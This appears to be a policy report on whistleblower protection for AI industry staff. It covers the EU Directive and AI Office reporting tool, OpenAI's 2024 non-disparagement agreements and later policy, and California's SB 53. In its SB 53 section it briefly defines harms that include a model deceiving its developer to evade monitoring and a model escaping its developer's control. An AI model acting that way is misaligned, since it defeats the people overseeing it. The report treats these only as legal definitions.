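Authorities that receive reports must acknowledge them within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They must also tell the worker the final outcome of any investigation, under procedures set by national law. An authority that receives a report outside its remit must send it to the right body and inform the worker.

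Each authority's website must explain who qualifies for protection, how to make a report, what feedback to expect and when, and how the authority will protect confidentiality. It must also describe the remedies for retaliation, say where to get confidential advice, and state whether the authority records phone calls. The authority must review its procedures at least every three years.

Member states must also ensure that anyone can get free, independent advice. Koivula and Koch describe how some countries do this in their guide to the Directive for AI workers. Belgium's Federal Institute for Human Rights offers whistleblowers legal, psychological and financial help. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner helps people work out whether a disclosure would qualify before they make it, which is useful to someone who cannot tell whether a worrying test result is a breach.

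The Directive does much less to inform employers. Authority staff have to explain reporting procedures to "any interested person", which would include a company. But regulators in Australia and Japan taught companies how to run a channel or checked that they had one, and the Directive does not require authorities to do either.

### What is known about company practice

According to the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026), a survey in 2017, before the Directive, found that 5% of Europeans had experienced or witnessed corruption, and that 81% of them had not reported it. (The EESC, the European Economic and Social Committee, advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and civil society.) In a public consultation the same year, 85% of respondents thought workers rarely or very rarely reported threats to the public. People who answer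 a consultation on whistleblowing are hardly typical, but repeating the survey would be a reasonable test of whether reporting has increased.

There is much less official evidence from after the national laws took effect. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation and application of Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2024) examined whether member states had written the Directive into their laws. It did not cover how the rules worked in practice because there was too little useful information, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission Report on EU Whistleblowing Directive*. The Directive also required a report on the impact of the national laws by December 2025. The evaluation was still under way in April 2026, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

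The EESC's contribution to that evaluation drew on 84 organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Of the 40 that completed its questionnaire, 13 were public authorities and only four were business or employer organisations. These organisations may know much about why reporting channels fail, but they cannot show how many companies have such channels or how often reports lead to problems being fixed.

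National statistics will not fill this gap, because member states do not have to collect data on internal reports. They must send the Commission annual figures on reports to authorities, the resulting investigations and the money recovered, but only if the figures are available centrally. If companies fixed problems so well that fewer workers needed to go to an authority, the official figures would show a decline in reporting.

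Researchers could make better comparisons because the rules reached companies at different times. Employers with 250 or more workers were due to have internal reporting channels by December 2021, but member states could give those with 50 to 249 workers until December 2023. Where a government kept to this timetable, a company with 240 workers would make a good comparison for one with 260. Researchers could also compare countries that passed their laws late with those that passed them early.

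### Why compliance was late and uneven

Most companies had no duty under the Directive until their own government acted, and many governments were slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against most member states, and the delays led to significant fines. All 27 now have a law, but Whistleblowing Monitor considers none of them fully compliant. The Commission also found faults, including in the conditions for protection, the measures against retaliation and the penalties. By April 2026, however, it had taken no enforcement action over the content of these laws, so a government could avoid fines for lateness by passing a weak law.

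The Directive requires member states to penalise anyone who obstructs a report, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower or reveals their identity. It does not require penalties for failing to set up a reporting channel, so the consequences depend on national law. Japan's original law had a similar gap, and some employers knowingly ignored their duty.

It is also unclear whether one hotline at headquarters can serve every subsidiary in a corporate group. The Directive places the duty to set up a channel on each "legal entity", so a group with five subsidiaries of 300 workers each would seem to need five channels. It lets entities with 50 to 249 workers share resources for receiving and investigating reports, but has no such provision for larger ones. However, it also lets any employer use a third party to run its channel, and a parent company is arguably a third party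 to its subsidiary. On the text alone, the stricter reading, that each large subsidiary needs its own channel, seems better to me, because the limit on sharing would have little effect if large subsidiaries could avoid it by calling their parent a third party.

The practical arguments for local and central reporting channels are more evenly balanced. Staff can find a local channel more easily, and headquarters will find it harder to ignore. A central channel is further from the local manager whom a worker may be accusing, and its staff have more expertise. If a model's developers are all in California, a compliance officer in Dublin can do little about a dangerous test result except send it to them. An AI company would probably need both a local person to receive reports and a way to pass them to the parent company's board.

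### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Its whistleblower rule, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, is a single sentence applying the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers such models can create. In LawAI's bioweapon example, releasing the model without adequate safeguards would arguably breach this duty, so in the EU the engineer could report a breach of law and not merely a danger.

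This protection still starts on 2 August 2026, despite later amendments to the Act. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Article 87 has no starting date of its own, so it follows the Act's general date, which is unchanged in the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not change the dates of obligations it did not specifically address.

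The duties on developers of general-purpose models had begun a year earlier, in August 2025. During that year, staff who reported their employer for breaking the new rules could not be sure of protection. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already applied, because the AI Act is a product safety law. The Commission held that protection would not apply automatically before August 2026, but might apply in some cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

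Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether the protection would cover risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. A developer may use a powerful model for its own research well before releasing it, so staff could be least certain of their rights when nobody outside the company knows the model exists. Koivula and Koch also warned that some member states might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws.

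### A false risk report at an Irish subsidiary

Suppose an engineer works in Dublin for the 300-worker Irish subsidiary of an American AI developer. The developer has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so it must give the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises advanced models, a report explaining why each model's systemic risks are acceptable. The engineer has seen test results suggesting that the report for a forthcoming model is false because the model gives far more help with biological weapons than the report states.

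Because the Code is voluntary, a departure from it is not necessarily a breach of EU law. The engineer would be safer saying that the developer has failed in its legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and giving the false report as evidence. The engineer needs reasonable grounds for the claim but doesn't have to be right. Having seen the results should help, although an engineer who knows that a later test overturned them would be in a weak position.

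The Directive covers breaches at the worker's own organisation and at any other they have contact with through work, so it doesn't matter that the American parent wrote the report. The engineer's Irish contract matters more because, as Koivula and Koch explain, the working relationship must be governed by EU law for the worker to be protected. A colleague in California with an American contract could send the same evidence to the AI Office but would not have the EU's protection against retaliation.

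The engineer can report to the subsidiary, an Irish authority or the AI Office, or to more than one of them. The table is for a hypothetical report made on Monday 11 January 2027.

| Recipient | Acknowledgment due | Feedback due |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary's internal channel | 18 January | 18 April at the latest |
| Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner | 18 January | About 11 April, or July in justified cases |
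| The AI Office | 20 January | About 11 April, or July in exceptional cases |

If the developer plans to release the model on 1 February, none of these deadlines guarantees a substantive answer in time. An engineer who reports only internally might not learn that the company disagrees until after the release. Reporting to the AI Office on the same day as the internal report would at least give the regulator a chance to ask questions before the release.

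Before the AI Office had a reporting channel, Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, though they noted that Ireland had not yet named a prescribed person for AI. But the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. The AI Office therefore looks like the better choice for this engineer, because it receives the developer's risk reports and employs people who can assess them.

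Suppose the manager gives the engineer a poor appraisal in March. The engineer would need to prove that they made the report and received the appraisal, and the employer would then have to justify the appraisal. If the report was anonymous, the engineer would have to reveal their identity to use this rule. The Directive provides for full compensation but leaves the details to national law, so an engineer who receives much of their pay in the American parent's shares would need advice on whether an Irish claim could recover those shares.

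Going to a newspaper in January would be risky. The engineer could argue that releasing the model risks irreversible damage, especially if anyone will be able to download it, but a court would decide only later whether the engineer had reasonable grounds for this belief.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its reporting channel on 24 November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can be employees, contractors, shareholders or managers, and can live outside the EU.

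Users of the AI Office's reporting channel can send a report and documents in any official EU language without giving a name. The AI Office can then ask questions through a secure inbox, where users can also follow the report's progress while staying anonymous. AIWI, which advised on drafting the channel's policies, says that three designated staff members receive all reports and that the office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

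According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

Managers might guess who sent an anonymous report if the AI Office asked the developer for one particular test result the following week. To reduce this risk, the office could follow Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice to investigate sometimes without a complaint. It could do so when signatories to the Code update the risk reports for their most capable models, which they generally have to do at least every six months. If the office routinely asked for the underlying test results, a request prompted by a whistleblower would stand out less.

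The tool also accepts some reports that the law does not protect. The Commission invited reports on possible breaches of the AI Act and on other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A worker who reports a danger that breaches no EU law might get a useful hearing, but would have to rely on confidentiality rather than legal protection.

A whistleblower who chooses the wrong form could lose their anonymity. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* requires names and contact details, and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A third channel, for companies that build products on someone else's model, also requires identification. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that a company accused through that channel can gain access to the file.

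The AI Office has considerable power to act on what it learns. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can inspect a developer's premises, examine records and question staff about AI systems that the developer has built on its own model. It can inspect only premises in the EU, so officials could search a developer's Dublin office but not its headquarters in California. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers.

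It is too early to say whether AI workers trust the tool. The training company AI CERTs found no published usage figures by early 2026. It reported that a similar Commission channel, for breaches of the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms, received 20 reports in 2024 after opening at the end of April. Even a few reports from inside a frontier developer could be valuable. AIWI expects the tool to improve companies' internal channels too, but testing this would require data from the companies.

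### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one. Four of them concern speaking up:

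- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know how to do so.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

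CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the last of these as a commitment not to retaliate, but the Code's wording is weaker. It lists them all as "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or", so a signatory could argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture without meeting every one. The retaliation example also covers only people who go to the authorities, not those who complain to their manager.

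The Code goes further than the Directive in other respects. Its example about retaliation covers information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It also applies to "any person", which would include the engineer's colleague in California. But that colleague could not sue under the Code and would depend on the AI Office to act.

The survey example may be the most useful. A developer that repeated it every year would have the before-and-after evidence that is missing almost everywhere else. Signatories must keep records of the measures they use to manage systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office could reasonably ask whether a company has surveyed its staff and what the staff said.

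*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the provisions on speaking up. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the AI Act and the whistleblower laws of the countries where it employs people, but it has not promised under the Code to survey its staff or remind them of their rights. Comparing Meta with the signatories would be a poor test of the Code, because Meta is only one company and California's SB 53 soon gave American developers other reasons to change their policies.

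## OpenAI's exit agreements and the first published policy, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI rewrote its exit contracts and published a whistleblowing policy in 2024, before any AI-specific whistleblower law applied to it. The case shows what general employment and securities law, journalists and the company's own staff could achieve without such a law.

### What departing staff had to sign

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the main points of Piper's account. The promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company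 they had already earned. A California employment lawyer called this threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign. He later estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

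That uncertainty made the agreement especially effective. Most people leaving a company have nothing urgent to report, so they weigh a certain loss against a freedom they may never use. The engineer in the earlier example had about $1.1 million in earned equity. Suppose the engineer expects OpenAI to carry out its threat and sees a 10% chance of one day having something important to say. Refusing to sign is better than signing and staying silent only if speaking on that day would be worth more than $11 million to the engineer.

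The secrecy clause also kept the terms from other employees, because a colleague who had signed could not warn them. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but he had accepted no new restrictions.

### The reversal in May 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within a day or so that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the clause, said he had not known about it, and added that staff had been fixing the exit papers for about a month. Vox then published leaked company documents which, according to Gizmodo, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Altman's signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

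On 23 May, less than a week after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units whether or not the person had signed, so Kokotajlo would keep his equity. The company also released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them either. Bloomberg said this released "a majority" of past employees. Outsiders could not easily check how many remained bound, since those people might not have been free to say so.

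Besides cancelling equity, OpenAI could put pressure on former staff by excluding them from private share sales. They depended on these sales to turn their shares into cash because the shares did not trade on a stock exchange. When senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would promise not to exclude critics from the sales, the company repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI staff asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief accusing the company of betraying its mission, as Fortune (2025) reported. The old exit terms would have made that very risky for anyone who had signed them, though some of the twelve may not have.

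### What the employees asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

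- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

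In the last principle, the signatories conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it before going to the public. A company could therefore hear concerns first if it built a channel that people trusted. British law similarly makes it harder to go to the press before telling the employer. The letter did not specify who would judge whether the process was adequate.

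William Saunders, one of the signatories, said that the non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI's dismissal of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had led to the four principles. The dismissal may help explain why all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Although the company had announced the end of its non-disparagement terms twelve days earlier, they could still lose their jobs.

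### The complaint to the SEC and Rule 21F-17

A complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public in July. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, set out the allegations in an August letter to Altman. According to the allegations, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also allegedly had to keep the agreements confidential and give up compensation that Congress had intended for whistleblowers, which would include awards under Dodd-Frank.

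The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding people who want to report securities violations to the SEC, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to listed companies, so being private did not exempt OpenAI. A company that fixes its contract afterwards can still be sanctioned. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to change the wording.

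Enforcement was increasing at the time. According to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reports by November 2024. Eleven of these came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year since the programme began in 2011. The largest penalty was $18 million. A penalty of that size would have little effect on a leading AI developer, but a public finding that it had silenced its staff might have more.

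Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the rule does little for someone worried about a dangerous model unless the company has misled investors about the danger. A company can comply with the rule by adding a sentence that permits reports to the SEC, and still forbid staff to criticise it in a newspaper. The SEC also cannot reverse a dismissal.

The SEC would not confirm or deny receiving the complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

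### Why an unenforceable contract can still work

LawAI's guide treats a silencing contract as a strong deterrent even if a court might not enforce it. GAO found some support for that view when it asked six organisations with experience of whistleblowing about broad confidentiality agreements. Most said such agreements can deter reports, and two of the specialists interviewed added that legal advice is expensive.

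This is informed opinion, and GAO gives no estimate of how many reports the agreements prevent. "Most" here means at least four of the six, several of which exist to help whistleblowers. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had more direct evidence. Some people had refused to talk to them, or had told them less, because of an agreement. Others talked only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

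OpenAI's terms also favored the company because it could carry out its threat without going to court. A company normally has to sue to collect damages for a broken promise, but one that reserves the right to cancel equity can do so itself, leaving the former employee to sue to get it back. OpenAI stressed that it had never used this right, but it would have had no need to if every former employee complied.

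### What OpenAI published in October

OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covers officers, employees and "extended workers". They can take a concern to a manager, human resources or the legal team, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern proves unfounded. It also forbids staff to try to identify anonymous callers. Some kinds of concerns go to the board's audit committee.

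The policy's example of an AI safety concern is a violation of law, regulation or company policy. Objections to business decisions, including product launches, go separately to the teams responsible for the subject. If a release broke no rule, an engineer's objection that it was dangerous could therefore go back to the people who had approved it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional views, by contrast, promised a decision on such objections.

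OpenAI set no deadlines and promised feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". It also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations. That is reasonable in a fraud case, where an amateur might destroy evidence, but a safety researcher could wonder whether running another test on the model would count as an investigation.

The policy protects external reports to three named federal agencies, including the SEC, and to any agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not enforce laws or regulations, so a report to it would not seem to qualify. The boldest of the employees' four requests was protection for warning the public after internal channels had failed, and the policy does not provide it. OpenAI had largely met the request about non-disparagement and equity, and partly met the one about anonymous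 reporting.

A policy also does not settle what happens if an employment contract contradicts it. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI which document would govern in that case, which an employee would want to know before relying on the policy.

### Law, publicity or staff pressure

Existing law does little to explain OpenAI's reversal in May. Rule 21F-17 was about 13 years old, and California's Silenced No More Act, which GAO also describes, had since 2022 barred exit agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work. Neither had kept OpenAI from using its lifelong terms. The company changed its position before anyone reported a complaint to the SEC, and it went further than Rule 21F-17 required. It could have met that rule by adding an exception for the SEC and keeping the rest of the clause.

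Publicity explains the timing much better, but its effect is hard to separate from that of staff pressure. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox article, and someone with access to the leaked documents must have released them. Current employees had a direct interest because they would be given the same papers when they left. Most likely, they learned of the secret terms from the article, and their anger, along with public embarrassment, led OpenAI to drop the terms.

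Altman said a fix was already under way, so the press may only have sped up the change. The timing of OpenAI's Integrity Line hotline gives this some support, since the company introduced it before the article, in March according to its letter to senators or in April according to OpenAI (2026). But a new hotline does not show that the company was about to release former staff from their promises, and Altman had offered only to help those who contacted him.

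The law seems to have mattered more after May. OpenAI sent staff another message and updated its documents in July, the month the SEC complaint became public. Grassley, a senior Republican senator, then asked for the revised agreements and for the number of times employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). The company answered that its policy protected reports to any government agency (Press Herald, 2024). The October document contains the same assurance and names the SEC, so the complaint and the senators' questions probably influenced its wording.

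No law required OpenAI to publish the policy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were subject to the same federal rules, and more than a year later none of them had published a comparable document. Law therefore does not easily explain OpenAI's decision, and neither does publicity alone, since Meta had had well-known whistleblower scandals of its own. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, alleged that her severance agreement broke Rule 21F-17, according to a later letter from Grassley. Transformer reported that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting her book. OpenAI may have acted differently because an organised group of current and former staff made specific demands, though one company's case is not enough to prove this. For much of 2024, California's legislature was also considering an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections, which gave every developer some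 reason to look responsible.

### What outsiders could see at the end of 2025

All three kinds of evidence about AI companies' internal reporting before California's law took effect concern documents. *AI Companies*, the page for the non-profit AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, distinguishes three levels of transparency. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. Level 1 requires publishing the policy, including its scope, channels, protections and timelines. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and whether staff trust the channel.

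AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. (Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, and OpenAI revised its own the following month.) The ratings cover only openness, so OpenAI passed Level 1 with a policy that has no timelines. Level 2 would be far more useful. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan had asked OpenAI for much of the information Level 2 covers, including how many reports the Integrity Line received, how many reached the board and whether anyone who reported was punished. Asking companies to publish such figures is reasonable. AIWI cites a study in which 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer.

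The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, instead asked the companies what their policies contain. In the July 2025 edition of its survey, xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its employees (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By November five companies had responded, but one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. The table gives some of the other four companies' answers.

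| Company's answer | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is public | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It explicitly covers credible safety concerns that may break no specific policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It explicitly covers misleading claims about AI capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It protects disclosures outside the company | Broadly | Only to a competent regulator | Broadly | Broadly |
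| It details how the company investigates alleged retaliation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It details remedies for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation | No | No | No | No |

The last row matters most to an employee weighing the risks of speaking up. Prohibiting retaliation may make it less likely, but none of the four companies said its policy specified compensation or reinstatement for employees who faced it anyway. OpenAI listed current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation, but not former employees, the group its exit agreements had silenced. The company said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in specific mutual agreements, but its confidentiality clauses could still limit public disclosure.

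Nobody outside the companies could verify most of these answers. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's answers with its published policy, and two seem more favorable than the text supports. The October 2024 policy does not explicitly cover safety concerns that involve no rule violation, although its list of examples is not exhaustive. OpenAI also chose the broadest option in a question about external disclosures that mentioned journalists and civil-society groups, but its accompanying note cited only the right to go to enforcement agencies. If OpenAI interpreted its published policy favorably, the companies whose policies outsiders could not read may have done the same.

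Whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy can depend on what counts as publication. In its first answer, Google DeepMind called its policy public and linked to Google's code of conduct, but added that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. AIWI did not accept that as publication.

Ratings of safety frameworks, such as Microsoft's 75% for speak-up culture, are even less informative. A company could score well by adding a well-phrased paragraph to its framework, or badly because it keeps good whistleblowing rules in a separate staff handbook.

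Employees can describe obstacles to reporting that would not appear in a policy document. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on the company's internal whistleblowing process.

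## California's SB 53 and what AI companies changed

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Several AI companies published or rewrote their whistleblowing policies around the same time, and the dates and wording of those policies give some evidence of the law's effect, at least on what companies put in writing.

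### What section 1102.5 already protected

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, and from adopting policies that prevent such reports. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The law therefore protects employees who have reported only internally, whereas employees must report to the SEC before they can use Dodd-Frank's remedy.

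The section leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to red-team and evaluate models. It also does not cover dangerous conduct that is legal, such as the release in LawAI's bioweapon example.

### What SB 53 added

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a more ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Act mostly requires developers to be open about how they manage risk. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

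The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a frontier developer to punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the Act. It gives the same protection to reports that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. Much depends on the definitions:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
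- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
- A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.
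- A critical safety incident is usually harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A covered employee at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from the company's smaller models as well as its largest, because the whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", a category with no computing threshold.

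A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Because the last option is limited to covered employees, a compliance officer with no authority over the employee counts only if the officer is also responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A company that sends its safety complaints to the compliance team has arguably given the team that responsibility, but the Act would be clearer if it said so.

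Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice permanently, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure staff acknowledge it. It may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making protected reports. This ban would cover part of what OpenAI's old exit agreements did, but a company can still forbid criticism of it in a newspaper.

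Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report that accuses them.

SB 53 thus uses all five ways a statute might change practice. British banks have similar duties, but no monthly deadline for feedback.

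### Which companies qualify

The Act does not require frontier developers to register, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power a company has used. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

That count is almost certainly out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing as models did in 2023. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, and Anthropic called itself a frontier AI developer when it supported the bill. All three very probably qualify as large frontier developers by now. xAI probably does too, because the test includes the revenue of companies under common control, which would include the social network X.

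SB 53 can cover a company without protecting all its staff. LawAI points out that California's Labor Code applies only to employment contracts governed by California law. A Google DeepMind researcher with a British contract would have to rely on Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, even if they sent the same warning to the same manager as a colleague in California.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a company is covered. Such verification would also help employees, who would find it hard to rely on the law without knowing whether it applies to their employer.

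### Two employees who report the same danger

Suppose two employees of a large frontier developer in San Francisco learn that an upcoming model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. One is a safety evaluator who ran the test, and the other works on the billing system and saw the results in a shared document. Each tells their manager that releasing the model could kill thousands of people, and the company fires them both.

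The evaluator is a covered employee, but the billing engineer almost certainly is not. The table shows when SB 53 or section 1102.5 would protect each of them, assuming they have reasonable cause for what they report.

| What they report | Safety evaluator | Billing engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The release is dangerous but breaks no rule | Protected | Not protected |
| The release breaks the company's published safety framework | Protected | Protected |
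| The company has published a misleading summary of the test | Protected | Protected |
| The same facts, but only to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

The engineer gains protection in the second and third rows because SB 53 turned some company promises into legal duties. A large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks California law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law. The engineer should therefore name the promise the company is breaking, not just call the model dangerous. Timing could also matter, because if the engineer complains before the release, the company may argue that it has not yet violated anything.

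This indirect effect may be the more important part of SB 53 for most staff, but it depends on what the company chose to promise. A vague framework is hard to violate, so it gives the billing engineer less to report.

Real cases will be less clear than this one. LawAI notes that anyone in information security arguably addresses the risk of a critical safety incident, since the theft of model weights can cause one. A narrower reading of "covered employee" might include only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Employees have to guess which reading a court will adopt, and may find out only after losing their jobs.

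The evaluator's protection is also limited. Neither a danger likely to kill 40 people nor one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents qualifies. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, whatever their scale. LawAI contrasts this with New York's law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can use the anonymous internal channel in good faith, but can sue over retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. An employee who reported an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under the Act if the company identified and dismissed them. Unlike Japan's amended law, SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company to try to identify the person who reported.

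### What retaliation could cost

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, does not report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. This penalty does not apply to retaliation. According to LawAI, the state penalty for retaliating is at most $10,000 under older Labor Code provisions, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

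An employee's lawsuit could cost the company more than the state penalty. An engineer who lost a year's pay of $557,000 could claim about 56 times as much, and the court can order the company to pay the engineer's legal fees. The burden of proof favours the employee, as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. Even so, damages of this size would be small for a leading AI developer.

For the employee, the most valuable remedy may be a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If a court restored the evaluator's job after three months, the loss would fall from $557,000 to about $139,000. Under the starting assumptions, the evaluator would then need to value the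 fix at about $251,000, instead of $1.0 million, for reporting to be worthwhile.

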